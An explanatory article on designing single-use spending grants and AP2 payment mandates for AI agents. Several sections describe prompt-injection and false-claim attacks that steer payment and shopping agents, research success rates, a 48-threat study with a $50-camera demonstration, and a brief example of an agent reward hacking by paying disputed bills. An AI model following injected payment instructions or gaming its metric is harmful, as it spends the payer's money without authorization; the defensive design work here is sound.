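# Single-use spending grants for AI agents, bound to one payee and one amount

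## What a spending grant is and why a general permission to pay is risky

A single-use spending grant is a tamper-proof record that permits one payment to one payee, for one amount, before a set time. It lets an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software) get a bill paid without holding the money or the card. The more familiar arrangement is a standing permission to pay repeatedly, such as a stored card number or an unlimited allowance on an account.

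Suppose a firm has an agent that handles supplier bills, and Northgate Print has sent invoice 4417 for $1,840.00. The firm could give the agent a company card with a $10,000 monthly limit and tell it to pay. Or it could issue a grant for this one payment, valid until Friday.

With the card, the firm can lose up to $10,000 a month to anyone who takes cards. The limit renews on the first, so a thief who starts on the 31st can take $10,000 that day and another $10,000 the next, and the loss keeps growing each month until someone reads a statement and cancels the card. With the grant, the firm can lose at most $1,840.00. Provided the grant names the right account, only Northgate can receive the money, and that restriction matters more than the smaller amount. A thief who doesn't control Northgate's account gets nothing, though the firm might still regret the payment if the brochures never arrive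 or the bill was padded.

These figures are for a single grant. An agent that can obtain ten grants puts ten payments at risk, so a designer also has to cap the total.

### How permission to pay one bill becomes permission to pay anyone

The firm gives the agent the card to pay Northgate, but nothing on the card records that purpose. The instruction is in the agent's prompt, the text that the model works from, while an ordinary card number can be used to pay any merchant that accepts the card. When a charge arrives, the bank can check that the card is valid and has room under its limit, but it can't compare the charge with invoice 4417 because it has no copy of the invoice.

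*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that a valid credential proves that a request comes from a known program but doesn't prove that the request fits the task or the recipient. Lowering the spending limit doesn't solve this problem. In an example from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, and its agent then finds a cheaper quote elsewhere. The purchase is under the card limit even though nobody approved it.

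*SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes a close equivalent in blockchain payments called a token allowance. The owner lets a chosen spender move tokens up to a preset maximum. The token's code checks who is spending and how much, but under ERC-20, the common token standard, the spender picks the recipient.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) treats giving an agent an unconstrained corporate card or private key as unacceptable, but also argues for payments with little friction. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) proposes resolving this tension by separating the money from the permission to spend it. The treasury keeps the funds in one place, and the software gets authority to spend them on approved things.

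### What can go wrong

The threat that gets the most attention is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that the attack is so hard to stop because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. The model predicts the next fragment of text from everything it is given, including both the firm's orders and a stranger's email. So an attacker might write to the firm's invoice inbox that Northgate has changed banks and that payment for 4417 should go to a new account.

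Surapani and colleagues describe how this can happen. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits that the original task was only to read. The finance agent's credential is valid, so the payment goes through, and the service that receives the request cannot detect that an outsider's email prompted it. People do attempt attacks on payment agents when there is money to gain. *APort Vault* (2026) counted 4,371 attempts against one such agent in a public contest.

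David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and advises designers to assume that an attacker can do whatever the agent's tools can do. Protection then has to come from deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code outside the model that restricts the system's actions.

An agent can also lose money without an attacker. It could mistake the invoice number for the amount and pay $4,417.00, or miss a confirmation and pay twice, for a total of $3,680.00. A $10,000 limit would not prevent either error.

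An agent may also pursue something other than its task. Developers train agents on measurable goals that stand in for what they want, and an agent can learn to satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose, a failure known as reward hacking. If the firm scores an agent on how quickly it clears bills, the agent might pay the disputed ones too. Surapani and colleagues conclude that an agent's objective is not a reliable guide to what its user authorized, and that the check on its authority therefore belongs outside the agent. Training does make models propose fewer unauthorized actions, and they treat it as a first filter.

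Finally, someone can steal the credential. A card number that the agent can read may end up in a log or in a message to another service, and anyone who finds it there can use it without the agent. Users make theft easier when they overshare credentials with their agents, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has seen people do, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

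A designer doesn't have to estimate how likely each of these is. *ActWithin* (2026), a scheme for limiting wrong payments by agents, assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. The attacker can choose any payment the payer has authorized, change the order of payments, leave some out or submit one again, but cannot forge the payer's signature, alter a signed record or touch the accounts. This seems the right starting assumption because, whether the agent is fooled or careless or its credential is stolen, the designer has to work out what could happen with the authority the agent holds.

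### The confused deputy

The problem predates language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which turned users' code into programs the machine could run, had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

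It is hard to say whose fault this was. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but it could not specify which authority it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. By then, the rule for when a program could open a file already contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

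An agent with a company card is in the same position as the compiler. The firm gives it the power to pay, a stranger can name the payee in an email, and the bank sees a valid card.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an idea that operating-system researchers had worked out in the mid-1960s. In their design, the system keeps a list for each running program. Each entry points to one particular object, such as a stretch of memory, and specifies what the program may do with it, such as read it but not change it. The program can't touch anything that isn't on its list. With capabilities, a Tymshare user would have given the compiler a capability for an output file instead of a file name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give. A capability both identifies the file and authorizes writing to it. Similarly, a spending grant names a payment and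 permits it in a single record.

How well a capability limits risk depends on how narrow it is. Surapani and colleagues point out that a capability for a whole email service still grants too much access, and that capabilities work best when each covers one invocation on one specific object for a limited time. A capability to use the company card would still be a standing permission. The researchers also found no agent framework that applies these limits from end to end.

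The Tymshare analogy makes the grant look safer than it is in one respect, because the compiler's user handed over the capability, whereas the agent has to ask for it. An agent that believes the email about Northgate's new bank will ask for a grant to pay the new account, and if the approver misses the change, the thief gets $1,840.00 through a valid grant. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and grants don't change that. They do leave a confused agent with less to misuse, since every grant it holds is for a payment that the firm has approved.

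### One grant from request to receipt

Five parties take part. The payer is the person or organisation whose money is spent, here the firm. The agent can ask for a payment but can't make one. The issuer is the trusted component that creates a grant after approval. The executor is a separate component that holds the payment credentials, checks the grant and pays. The payee receives the money, and the grant identifies it by account rather than by name, because anyone can copy the name on a letterhead.

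A digital signature is a value that the issuer computes from a record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the issuer signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing an invoice by one cent changes its hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct another invoice with the same hash. A nonce is a value used only once, so that a system can recognise a grant it has already seen.

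For invoice 4417 the sequence is as follows.

1. The agent reads the invoice and asks the issuer for a grant to pay Northgate $1,840.00.
2. The issuer shows these terms to someone at the firm, or tests them against rules that the firm set earlier.
3. If the answer is yes, the issuer writes and signs the grant. It contains Northgate's account, the amount, the expiry time, a nonce and a hash of the invoice, called the order digest.
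4. The agent redeems the grant: it presents it to the executor to have the payment made.
5. The executor checks the signature, the terms and the expiry time, confirms that the nonce is new, and marks it as used.
6. The executor pays Northgate, with credentials that the agent has never seen.
7. The executor signs a receipt, which records that it accepted this particular grant, and sends it to the agent and the firm.

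Should the agent present the grant again, the executor will find the nonce on its list and refuse.

*Provable Authority* (2026) works through a similar sequence for a company called Acme. A ledger sets aside $3,800, and a gateway issues a one-time credential with an expiry time and a digest of the transaction. The program that connects to the payment network recomputes the digest, uses up the credential, submits the payment and logs each stage through to settlement. The paper also specifies that when a human approves a payment beyond the agent's own limits, the approval covers only that transaction and does not change the agent's standing authority, so exceptions do not widen the next month's permission.

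The executor still holds the card credentials, so an attacker who takes it over gets them. *ActWithin* therefore treats the point of execution as trusted, whether it is one program or several that behave as one. This is safer than leaving the credentials with a component that reads strangers' emails, because the executor only has to check grants.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

The most prominent public design of this kind is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced on 16 September 2025. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and transferred the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open authentication standards (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The alliance announced on 28 April that it would draw on AP2 for its own specifications (FIDO Alliance, 2026). AP2 is not yet a finished standard. Help Net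 Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported that it still had to go through review and further development in a working group whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. As of December 2026, version 0.2 remains the current specification on the protocol's website.

AP2's signed authorizations are called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these particular goods, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that it may pay for them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives each a closed and an open form. A closed mandate covers one finished purchase. The closed checkout and payment mandates carry the same hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can attach the payment mandate to a different order. An open mandate is for a user who will be away: it sets limits, such as a budget, and the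 agent later fills in closed mandates within those limits and signs them with its own key. (Documents for version 0.1 speak of intent mandates and cart mandates instead.)

For Northgate's bill, a closed payment mandate for $1,840.00 works almost like a grant. An open mandate for "printing, up to $2,000" leaves more decisions to the agent and falls between a grant and a standing permission. Under AP2, the agent receives a payment credential restricted to the purchase and passes it to the merchant, whereas with a spending grant, payment credentials never leave the executor.

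The AP2 specification describes the agent as "a potential attacker" and requires every role to do its checking in deterministic code. According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), which covers version 0.1, signatures, expiry times and the binding of a mandate to a key guarantee that the mandate is intact, authentic and in date. But Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 and found that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent when someone has manipulated what the agent read before the signing. They demonstrated this on their own testbed because they could find no complete public deployment of AP2.

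## What the grant must specify

The executor can enforce only the terms that the grant contains. If the issuer leaves out the expiry time, the signature is still valid, and the grant never expires. The grant for invoice 4417 needs eight fields.

| Field | In the grant for invoice 4417 | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payer account | The firm's operating account | The executor pays Northgate from the account that holds the staff's wages. |
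| Payee identifier | Northgate's account number | A thief who goes by the name Northgate Print collects the $1,840.00. |
| Amount | 184000 cents | Northgate asks for $2,300.00, and the executor has no figure to compare it with. |
| Currency | US dollars | The executor sends 1,840 pounds. |
| Order digest | A hash of invoice 4417 | The agent uses the grant to pay an older Northgate bill for $1,840.00, which the firm disputes. |
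| Permitted redeemer | The public key of the firm's agent | Somebody finds the grant in a log and redeems it before the brochures arrive. |
| Validity window | From issue until Friday | The firm pays by cheque, and in March the agent comes across the grant and pays again. |
| Nonce | A long random number | The agent presents the grant twice, and the executor takes the second attempt for a new order. |

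Leaving out the payee identifier is the worst of these mistakes. Leaving out the permitted redeemer is less serious. It makes the grant a bearer authorization, which anyone with a copy can submit, but the money still goes to Northgate, so the main risk is payment at the wrong time. The redeemer field is easy to add. The issuer writes the agent's public key into the grant, and the executor asks whoever presents it to sign a fresh message with the matching secret key. If the firm wants its brochures before it pays, the validity window needs a start as well as an end.

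The designer has to decide which document to hash for the order digest. AP2 hashes an order that the merchant has already signed. UCP (2026), the specification of a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires the mandate sent to the merchant to contain the whole signed order, so the buyer's signature covers the seller's. If Northgate later insists that the price was $2,300.00, the firm can produce Northgate's signature on $1,840.00. If the firm had instead hashed the PDF that arrived by email, it would have only its own claim about what Northgate asked.

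A plain hash can also leak the price. Someone who has Northgate's template and knows everything on the invoice except the total could hash a version for every cent up to $10,000.00 and see which one matches. A laptop can make those million attempts in about a second. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* relies on randomness in the merchant's signature to prevent this guessing, and requires a salt (random data mixed in before hashing) where the signature scheme has none. A grant that hashes an unsigned invoice should always include a salt.

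### Dynamic linking in EU law

Banks in the European Union already work under a similar rule. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, which means payers prove who they are in at least two independent ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments, Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the integrity of what the payer sees, because the code offers little protection if the screen shows a different payee from the one the code is tied to.

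The European Banking Authority (EBA) has clarified that the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical method and that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

The order digest ties the grant to what is being paid for. Dynamic linking doesn't do this, because its code covers only the payee and the amount. If the firm owed Northgate $1,840.00 on each of two invoices, the same code would work for either.

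Article 5 still applies in December 2026, though EU legislators are close to replacing the directive behind it. The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled a vote on the new Payment Services Regulation for 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably from late 2028 or early 2029. Mondaq's *PSD3 And PSR* describes the new package as refining and extending the authentication rules, so there is little reason to expect that the code will no longer be tied to the amount and payee.

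### Identifying the payee

A web address is harder to copy than a name, but a thief can register one that differs by a hyphen, or take over the real one if its owner lets it lapse. Even a genuine address doesn't determine which bank account receives the money.

AP2 requires every merchant to have an identifier and a name, and makes a website optional. But AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the page that defines the format, gives an example list of allowed payees in which an entry has only a name and a website. A payment passes the check if its payee is in the list. A program that compares whole entries would therefore refuse the genuine merchant, because the merchant's entry in the payment also has an identifier. A programmer might fix this by comparing only names, but then an impostor with the same name would pass.

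EU law doesn't require a particular payee identifier. The EBA accepts the IBAN (international bank account number), or a code that contains only part of it or none of it, as long as the bank still meets the requirements of Article 5. The question arose because some authentication devices have only number keys and can't take an IBAN's letters. Software doesn't have this problem, so a grant should contain the full identifier.

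The identifier must come from a source that the agent can't edit. In the safest arrangement, the agent never supplies an account number. It asks to pay supplier 118, and the issuer looks up the account in the firm's supplier directory. The email about Northgate's new bank then can't affect the grant, because the agent has nowhere to enter the new account. The attacker now has to get the directory changed, so someone at the firm should confirm every change by calling a number that was on file before the change was requested.

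Banks can help the firm check what goes into the directory. Since 9 October 2025, euro-area payment providers have had to offer to check the payee's name against the account on euro transfers, The Paypers reports, and the new regulation would extend this check to all credit transfers, probably in mid-2029. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) notes that the check may use an account identifier other than an IBAN. The check should catch a stranger's account passed off as Northgate's, but it won't catch a thief who sets up a company called Northgate Print and opens an account in its name. For that the firm needs an identifier unique to the real supplier, such as a tax number or a legal entity identifier (an international code for registered organisations), both of which the new rules allow for companies, according to Mondaq.

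On a marketplace, the party that takes the money is not the one that supplies the goods. If the firm had ordered its brochures through an online print marketplace, the payment would go to the marketplace's account, and a grant naming only that account could be used to pay any seller on the site. The grant should therefore also name the seller, by the marketplace's identifier, and the order digest should cover an order that lists the seller. The executor can ensure that the marketplace receives $1,840.00, but has to trust the marketplace to pass it on to Northgate. Payment processors that collect for thousands of shops through one account raise the same problem.

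AP2 has an optional field for one kind of intermediary, the payment initiation service provider, which starts a bank transfer on a customer's behalf. A designer should keep this field separate from the payee field, as AP2 does.

Occasionally the payee changes for a legitimate reason, such as when a supplier sells an unpaid invoice to a finance company, which then collects the money itself. This looks the same to the executor as the fraud about Northgate's new bank, so the firm should confirm the change, update the directory and issue a new grant.

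### An exact amount or a ceiling

Northgate's bill has a known total, and the grant should state it exactly. Other purchases have no final price when the payer approves them. The European Banking Federation used online groceries as an example when it argued to the EBA for flexibility. The supermarket weighs the vegetables and replaces out-of-stock items at four in the morning, when the customer isn't around to approve a new total. The federation wanted banks to accept a higher final amount if the customer had agreed that it might vary and the increase stayed within reasonable expectations.

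The EBA did not accept this. When the payer knows the exact amount in advance, the final amount must match it. If the payer doesn't know the exact amount of a card payment, they approve a maximum. A charge up to that maximum can go ahead, but for a higher one the bank must authenticate the payer again or decline.

A ceiling in a grant protects the payer as long as the approver has looked at the ceiling itself and accepted that the bill might reach it.

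Visa used to let merchants charge more than the authorized amount in some cases, such as up to 20% more for a tip. Elavon (2021), a card processor, told merchants that Visa had removed these tolerances in the European Economic Area because of the EBA's position. In the UK, merchants could still go 15% over while talks with the regulator continued. When the total was uncertain, Elavon preferred that merchants authorize the known amount and add a second charge later. Alternatively, they could ask the customer to authenticate the highest likely total and then charge only what was due. This second option tends to confuse customers, who see a figure larger than the price of their goods, and can leave money reserved indefinitely if the merchant forgets to release the rest. The equivalents for grants are a second grant for the difference and a single grant with a ceiling.

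A merchant can usually calculate tax and fixed-rate shipping once it has the delivery address, so the agent should get the total including both before it asks for a grant. If the carrier will set the shipping price later, the grant can cap shipping separately, so that a seller who saves on freight can't add the difference to the price of the goods. The payer should choose any tip before approving the grant, since nobody else has a reason to keep it low. For a payment in a foreign currency, the grant can fix the amount the payee receives and cap the amount that leaves the payer's account. If Northgate billed £1,400.00, for example, the grant might specify exactly £1,400.00 to Northgate and at most $1,900.00 from the payer, including fees.

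### Reissuing the grant or allowing 5% more

Suppose Northgate adds $46.00 for delivery after the firm has approved $1,840.00, bringing the total to $1,886.00. If the grant requires the exact amount, the executor refuses the higher sum, Northgate sends a revised invoice, and someone at the firm approves a new grant. The issuer has to cancel the old grant before issuing the new one, or the agent will hold two live grants worth a total of $3,726.00. If the grant allows a 5% margin, the executor accepts anything up to $1,932.00, and the payment goes through without another approval.

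The margin is a poor bargain for this firm. Suppose the firm pays 200 bills of this size a year, one in ten of them changes after approval, and each new approval takes five minutes from a bookkeeper who costs $60 an hour. Reissuing then costs 20 × $5, or $100 a year. The margin saves that $100 but lets suppliers add $92.00 to any bill unnoticed, which could cost the firm as much as $18,400.00 a year. A supplier that discovers the margin has an incentive to use it, and two bills padded by the full $92.00 would more than cancel the saving.

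A tolerance makes more sense for small, urgent purchases. On a $12.00 taxi ride, 5% is 60 cents, and interrupting someone to approve the difference would take time worth more than that. Even then, it is better to show the approver a fixed limit, "up to $12.60", than to leave a general 5% tolerance in the executor's settings, where it will also apply to the next $50,000 invoice.

### AP2's closed and open payment mandates

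A closed Payment Mandate in AP2 has five required fields. `vct` gives the type and version of the record. `transaction_id` is the order digest. `payee` identifies the merchant, and `payment_amount` is a currency code and a whole number of minor units, so 27999 with USD means $279.99. `payment_instrument` identifies the card or account to charge and can include a description for the user to read.

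An open mandate replaces most of these values with limits. If the firm wanted its agent to find a printer by itself, the two forms would compare as follows.

| Term | Closed mandate for invoice 4417 | Open mandate for printing |
|---|---|---|
| Order | `transaction_id`: hash of Northgate's signed order | `payment.reference`: hash of an open checkout mandate that limits what the agent may buy |
| Payee | `payee`: Northgate | `payment.allowed_payees`: Northgate and two other printers |
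| Amount | `payment_amount`: 184000, USD | `payment.amount_range`: up to 200000, USD |
| Payer account | `payment_instrument`: the firm's card | `payment.allowed_payment_instruments`: any card on a list |
| Date | `execution_date`: optional, and immediate if absent | `payment.execution_date`: an earliest and a latest date |
| Agent's key | Not a field | `cnf`: compulsory |

Under the open mandate, a confused agent could pay either of the other printers $2,000.00 without breaking any limit in the table. The open mandate requires the agent's key because it isn't yet tied to one transaction. If it didn't require the key, anyone who copied the mandate could complete a purchase. AP2 also has limits for repeated payments, which make an open mandate more like a standing permission.

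A spending grant should require an expiry time, a nonce and the name of the intended recipient. AP2's schema for closed mandates makes the expiry time optional and omits the other two. In AP2's own example, the open mandate lasts one hour, but the closed mandate has no expiry time of its own, and the nonce and recipient's name are in the signed wrapper around it. FARIGATE, a commercial service that checks AP2 payments, enforces the nonce and recipient when a developer supplies them and otherwise records those checks as skipped.

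The AP2 text requires a closed mandate to use the version label `mandate.payment.1`, but the table of fields lists it as `mandate.payment`. Programs must match the label exactly, so a mandate that follows the table will fail.

### Cents or dollars

AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units of money, which is more dangerous. It defines the `max` of an amount range as an integer in minor units, which for dollars means cents. The example directly below has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00. Since 100.50 isn't an integer, these amounts are presumably in dollars. A longer example on the same page uses cents, with 20000 for a limit of $200.00. The documentation for version 0.2, the current one, still contained the contradiction on 25 August 2026.

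Suppose the firm wants to cap printing at $2,000.00. If its developer copies the short example and writes 2000.00, a checker that expects cents will either reject the number or read it as $20.00 and refuse Northgate's bill. Either result is a nuisance, but no money is lost. If the developer instead follows the definition and writes 200000, but the checker's programmer followed the example, the limit becomes $200,000.00. The firm might not notice for months, because a correct bill for $1,840.00 passes under either limit. Until the mistake is fixed, a false bill for $150,000 would pass too.

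The budget limit, which caps the total of a series of payments, has a `max` with no stated unit and an example value of 1000.00. AP2's sample order has a similar discrepancy, with a pair of sneakers priced at 199.0 in the readable version but 19900 when the encoded version beneath it is decoded. FARIGATE warns developers that the sample tokens no longer match the specification and advises them to generate their own with AP2's software.

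Old habits may explain some of the differences in how amounts are written. Version 0.1 of AP2 represented $120 as 120.0, while another Google format counts whole dollars and billionths of a dollar in separate fields. Any of these conventions can work, but a program can't tell from a bare number which one is in use. Even "cents" doesn't suit every currency, because the yen has no minor unit in use and the Kuwaiti dinar is divided into 1,000. An amount of 184000 minor units could therefore be 184,000 yen or 184 dinars.

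A few precautions prevent most of these errors. The field name can include the unit, as in `amount_minor`. The executor should reject a decimal point instead of rounding. The approval screen should calculate the amount it displays from the same number the issuer is about to sign, so that the approver has a chance to notice a request for $184,000.00.

### Encoding the same terms as the same bytes

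A signature covers a particular string of bytes, but software can write the same terms as many different strings. In JSON, the text format that AP2 uses, one program may put the amount before the payee and another after it. Programs also differ in where they put spaces and whether they write 1840 or 1840.0. In AP2's sample mandate, the readable version masks most of the card number with bullet characters, while the encoded version writes each bullet as a six-character code, so the two records have different hashes even though a person would call them identical.

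Most often, a valid grant is rejected because the executor reads the string the issuer signed into memory and writes it out again slightly differently, so the signature no longer matches. Other failures are worse. If the executor recognises used grants by their hash instead of by a nonce, a copy with one extra space looks new, and Northgate gets paid twice. A record may also contain two amount fields. Some programs use the first and some the last, so the approver could see $18.40 while the executor reads $1,840.00 from the same signed grant.

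One remedy is a canonical encoding, which allows each record only one form. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785) fixes the order of the fields, removes optional spaces and allows one way to write each number. The other remedy is to keep the signed bytes and pass them along unchanged. The executor checks the signature on exactly what it received and only then reads the terms. AP2's mandates work this way, and it is the simpler method for a grant because nobody has to rebuild the record. UCP can't rely on it for the merchant's signature, which is stored without the text it covers, so whoever checks that signature has to reconstruct the order byte for byte. With either method, the executor should refuse a grant that has duplicate or unrecognised fields.

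Designers can take part of the format from OAuth, the common standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another service. OAuth has traditionally described permissions with short labels such as "payments", which are far too broad for a single bill. A 2023 extension, OAuth Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), lets a program request permission with structured details instead. The payment example in the standard has an amount, a currency, the payee's name and IBAN, and a reference. The amount is the text "123.50", in euros, so a system that combines it with AP2 has to convert the units. Under RFC 9396, designers define the fields for their own types of permission. For invoice 4417, the firm would still have to add an order digest and a nonce, and program its executor to refuse a second use.

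## Requesting, approving and issuing a grant

A grant's fields protect the payer only if someone trustworthy fills them in. It makes sense for the agent to propose the terms because it has read the invoice, but it has also read the rest of the inbox, some of which an attacker may have written. The issuer should therefore check each request and rely as little as possible on the agent's description of the purchase.

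For Northgate's bill, the request can contain just the supplier number (118), the invoice number (4417), the amount ($1,840.00) and the purchase order number (2093). The issuer's code then fetches the firm's own records. The purchase order lists 4,000 brochures at 46 cents each, which comes to $1,840.00. The supplier directory provides the account number, and the payment history shows no payment for invoice 4417. If the seller has signed the order, as merchants do under AP2, the code verifies the signature and reads the items and price from the signed order instead of the agent's summary.

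Requests that pass go to a person, or to a written policy such as "approve any bill under $500 that matches a purchase order". When something doesn't match, the code either refuses the request or sends it to a person with the discrepancy at the top of the screen. After approval, the issuer signs the grant and records the person or policy version that approved it.

| Record | What the code compares | What can still go wrong |
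|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Supplier, items and total | Northgate delivers only 3,000 of the 4,000 brochures. |
| Supplier directory | Payee's account | A thief persuaded the firm to change the entry last week. |
| Merchant-signed order | Seller, items and price | The order is genuine but for the wrong product. |
| Payment history | Invoice number | Northgate sends the same bill again as invoice 4431. |

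These comparisons are useful only if the agent can't write to the records. An agent that can raise purchase orders could create one to match a false bill. A firm too small to use purchase orders should send the bill to whoever ordered the brochures, because only that person knows what the firm agreed to buy.

### Who signs, and who controls the screen

If the agent held the issuer's signing key, it could issue itself a grant for any account and any amount, and the signature would pass the executor's check. Telling the agent to sign only approved terms wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker who can inject instructions can override that instruction.

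Control of the approval screen is almost as dangerous. Someone who sees "Northgate Print, $1,840.00" and taps "approve" has in effect approved whatever the issuer signs next. Aviv and colleagues list several ways this can fail in AP2. The summary on the screen may differ from the signed fields, the cart may change between review and signing, or the user may approve a decoy while the real mandate is signed. The issuer can prevent the first two by fixing the terms, generating the screen from them and then signing those same terms. To guard against decoys, the approver should confirm on a separate device, in an app whose display the agent can't alter.

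AP2 gives this job to a component called the trusted surface. The agent assembles the contents of a mandate and passes them to the surface, which displays them, asks for the user's consent and obtains the signature. AP2 allows the merchant, the payment processor and the provider of the payment credential to use language models, but the trusted surface may not use one or delegate any processing to one. Ordinary code must handle all the surface's communication. Otherwise, a merchant's text could influence the model that describes the merchant's offer to the user.

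Whether the mandate is closed or open, its contents come from the agent, so a trusted surface can display a misleading request quite faithfully.

### Spend requests in Stripe's Link wallet

Link, a consumer wallet from the payments company Stripe, already uses a similar procedure. Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) reported that agents' purchases through Link grew 38-fold in a month, though Stripe didn't disclose their number or value.

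Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes the steps. The agent creates a spend request with an amount and, for an ordinary card purchase, the merchant's name and web address. It also writes an explanation of at least 100 characters, which the customer reads when deciding whether to approve. The customer approves with a passkey, face scan or fingerprint. Link then gives the agent a one-time payment credential, such as a card number. If the agent later needs a higher amount, the customer must approve again.

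The biometric check keeps the agent from approving its own requests, but the agent writes much of what the customer reads. If a web page has deceived the agent, the agent's explanation will repeat the deception, probably in fluent and reassuring prose. An approval screen should keep this explanation visibly separate from the facts the issuer has checked. For two other kinds of credential, Link itself identifies the seller, which is safer.

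Link tells users that they are approving only the proposed amount, and that they are responsible for what the agent buys even if it accidentally buys a different product from the one they saw. A grant with an order digest offers more protection, because the approval applies to one particular order.

Link's help page lists two different time limits for customers to respond to a request, 30 minutes in one answer and 10 minutes in another. The limit in Stripe's documentation is 30 minutes, but Stripe's command-line tool stops waiting after 10 by default. If the agent then gives up and files a new request, the customer could have two live requests for one purchase. Stripe lets the agent attach an idempotency key, a label that makes a repeated request return the original instead of creating another.

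In Muse, Meta's personal agent, customers approve the total inside the chat, as Stripe announced in September 2026. Approving it there is convenient, but people are used to reading the model's own words in a chat. Aviv and colleagues list as a threat prompts that imitate AP2's consent step without leaving any record on the trusted surface. In a chat, ordinary code should draw the confirmation box, and the model should have no way to produce one that looks the same.

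### Manipulating the agent before anyone signs

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) ran an early test of how an attacker could exploit an AP2-style shopping agent. They built the agent on version 0.1 of the protocol with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first, it did so in all ten trials. Without the instruction, the agent ranked sensibly. In a second test, a malicious user tried to extract other customers' data and succeeded in two of ten trials. The signatures did not prevent either attack. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covered one shopping task and Google has since replaced that version of the protocol.

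Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, attacked the unmodified code of version 0.2 and found that the problem remained. Instructions in merchant text corrupted the cart in 56% of 50 trials on the model that AP2's sample agent uses by default. A subtler attack used a false claim instead of an instruction, for example that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. On that model's successor, the agent recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials. The researchers refined their wording over several rounds to get these rates, but a real merchant could do the same.

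The false claim succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time across seventeen Google models, but only 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Google's consumer assistant ignored the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all twelve when it fetched the same sentence from a web page, which is how a payment agent gets its invoices.

### 48 threats to AP2

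*Beyond the Mandate*, which Aviv and colleagues published in August 2026, is a much broader study of version 0.2. They divided a transaction into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping records afterwards, and identified five ways to deploy the protocol. In the simplest, one shopping agent communicates with one merchant agent. The others add separate tool servers, teams of agents, a marketplace or a tool server that both sides share. They identified 48 threats by asking, for each deployment, who might attack, at what point, with what access and for what purpose.

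They then scored each threat by averaging its technical severity score with a score for how much the use of AI agents amplifies it. They multiplied the average by 0.97 because the threats had been demonstrated but not seen in real attacks. Poisoning what an agent reads before signing, for example, scored (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2. Eight threats reached 7.0, the threshold for a high rating, in at least one deployment.

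The researchers' testbed covered all five designs, and their five demonstrations on it together include all eight high-rated threats.

### The $50 camera

In the first demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50 and then leaves. The agent is a team of smaller agents, one of which compares each proposed mandate with the user's request. This checking agent originally had to raise an alarm whenever the amount was too high or a restriction was missing. A later change to its prompt lets it accept such differences if the circumstances seem to justify them.

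The merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorization and that the payee will be decided at checkout. Its quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent's software converts this quote into an open mandate with a maximum of $80 and, because the quote included no payee, no restriction on who can be paid. The checking agent reads the merchant's explanation and accepts it.

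The trusted surface then shows the user a camera expected to cost $50 and presents the $80 ceiling and unrestricted payee as headroom for checkout. The screen shows no warning, and the user approves. The merchant issues a signed order for the same camera at $80, and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. Every signature is valid, and the price is within the signed limit.

The user loses $30 but could have lost more, because the mandate would also have allowed an $80 payment to a different merchant.

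Aviv and colleagues propose fixes at each step. Developers should control changes to the agents' prompts as carefully as changes to code, and a fixed rule outside the model should determine when to raise an alarm. Text from a merchant may include a fee but must never be used to justify a higher ceiling or a missing restriction. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum, state when there is no fixed payee, and reject a maximum above the user's limit or an open payee that the user didn't explicitly authorize.

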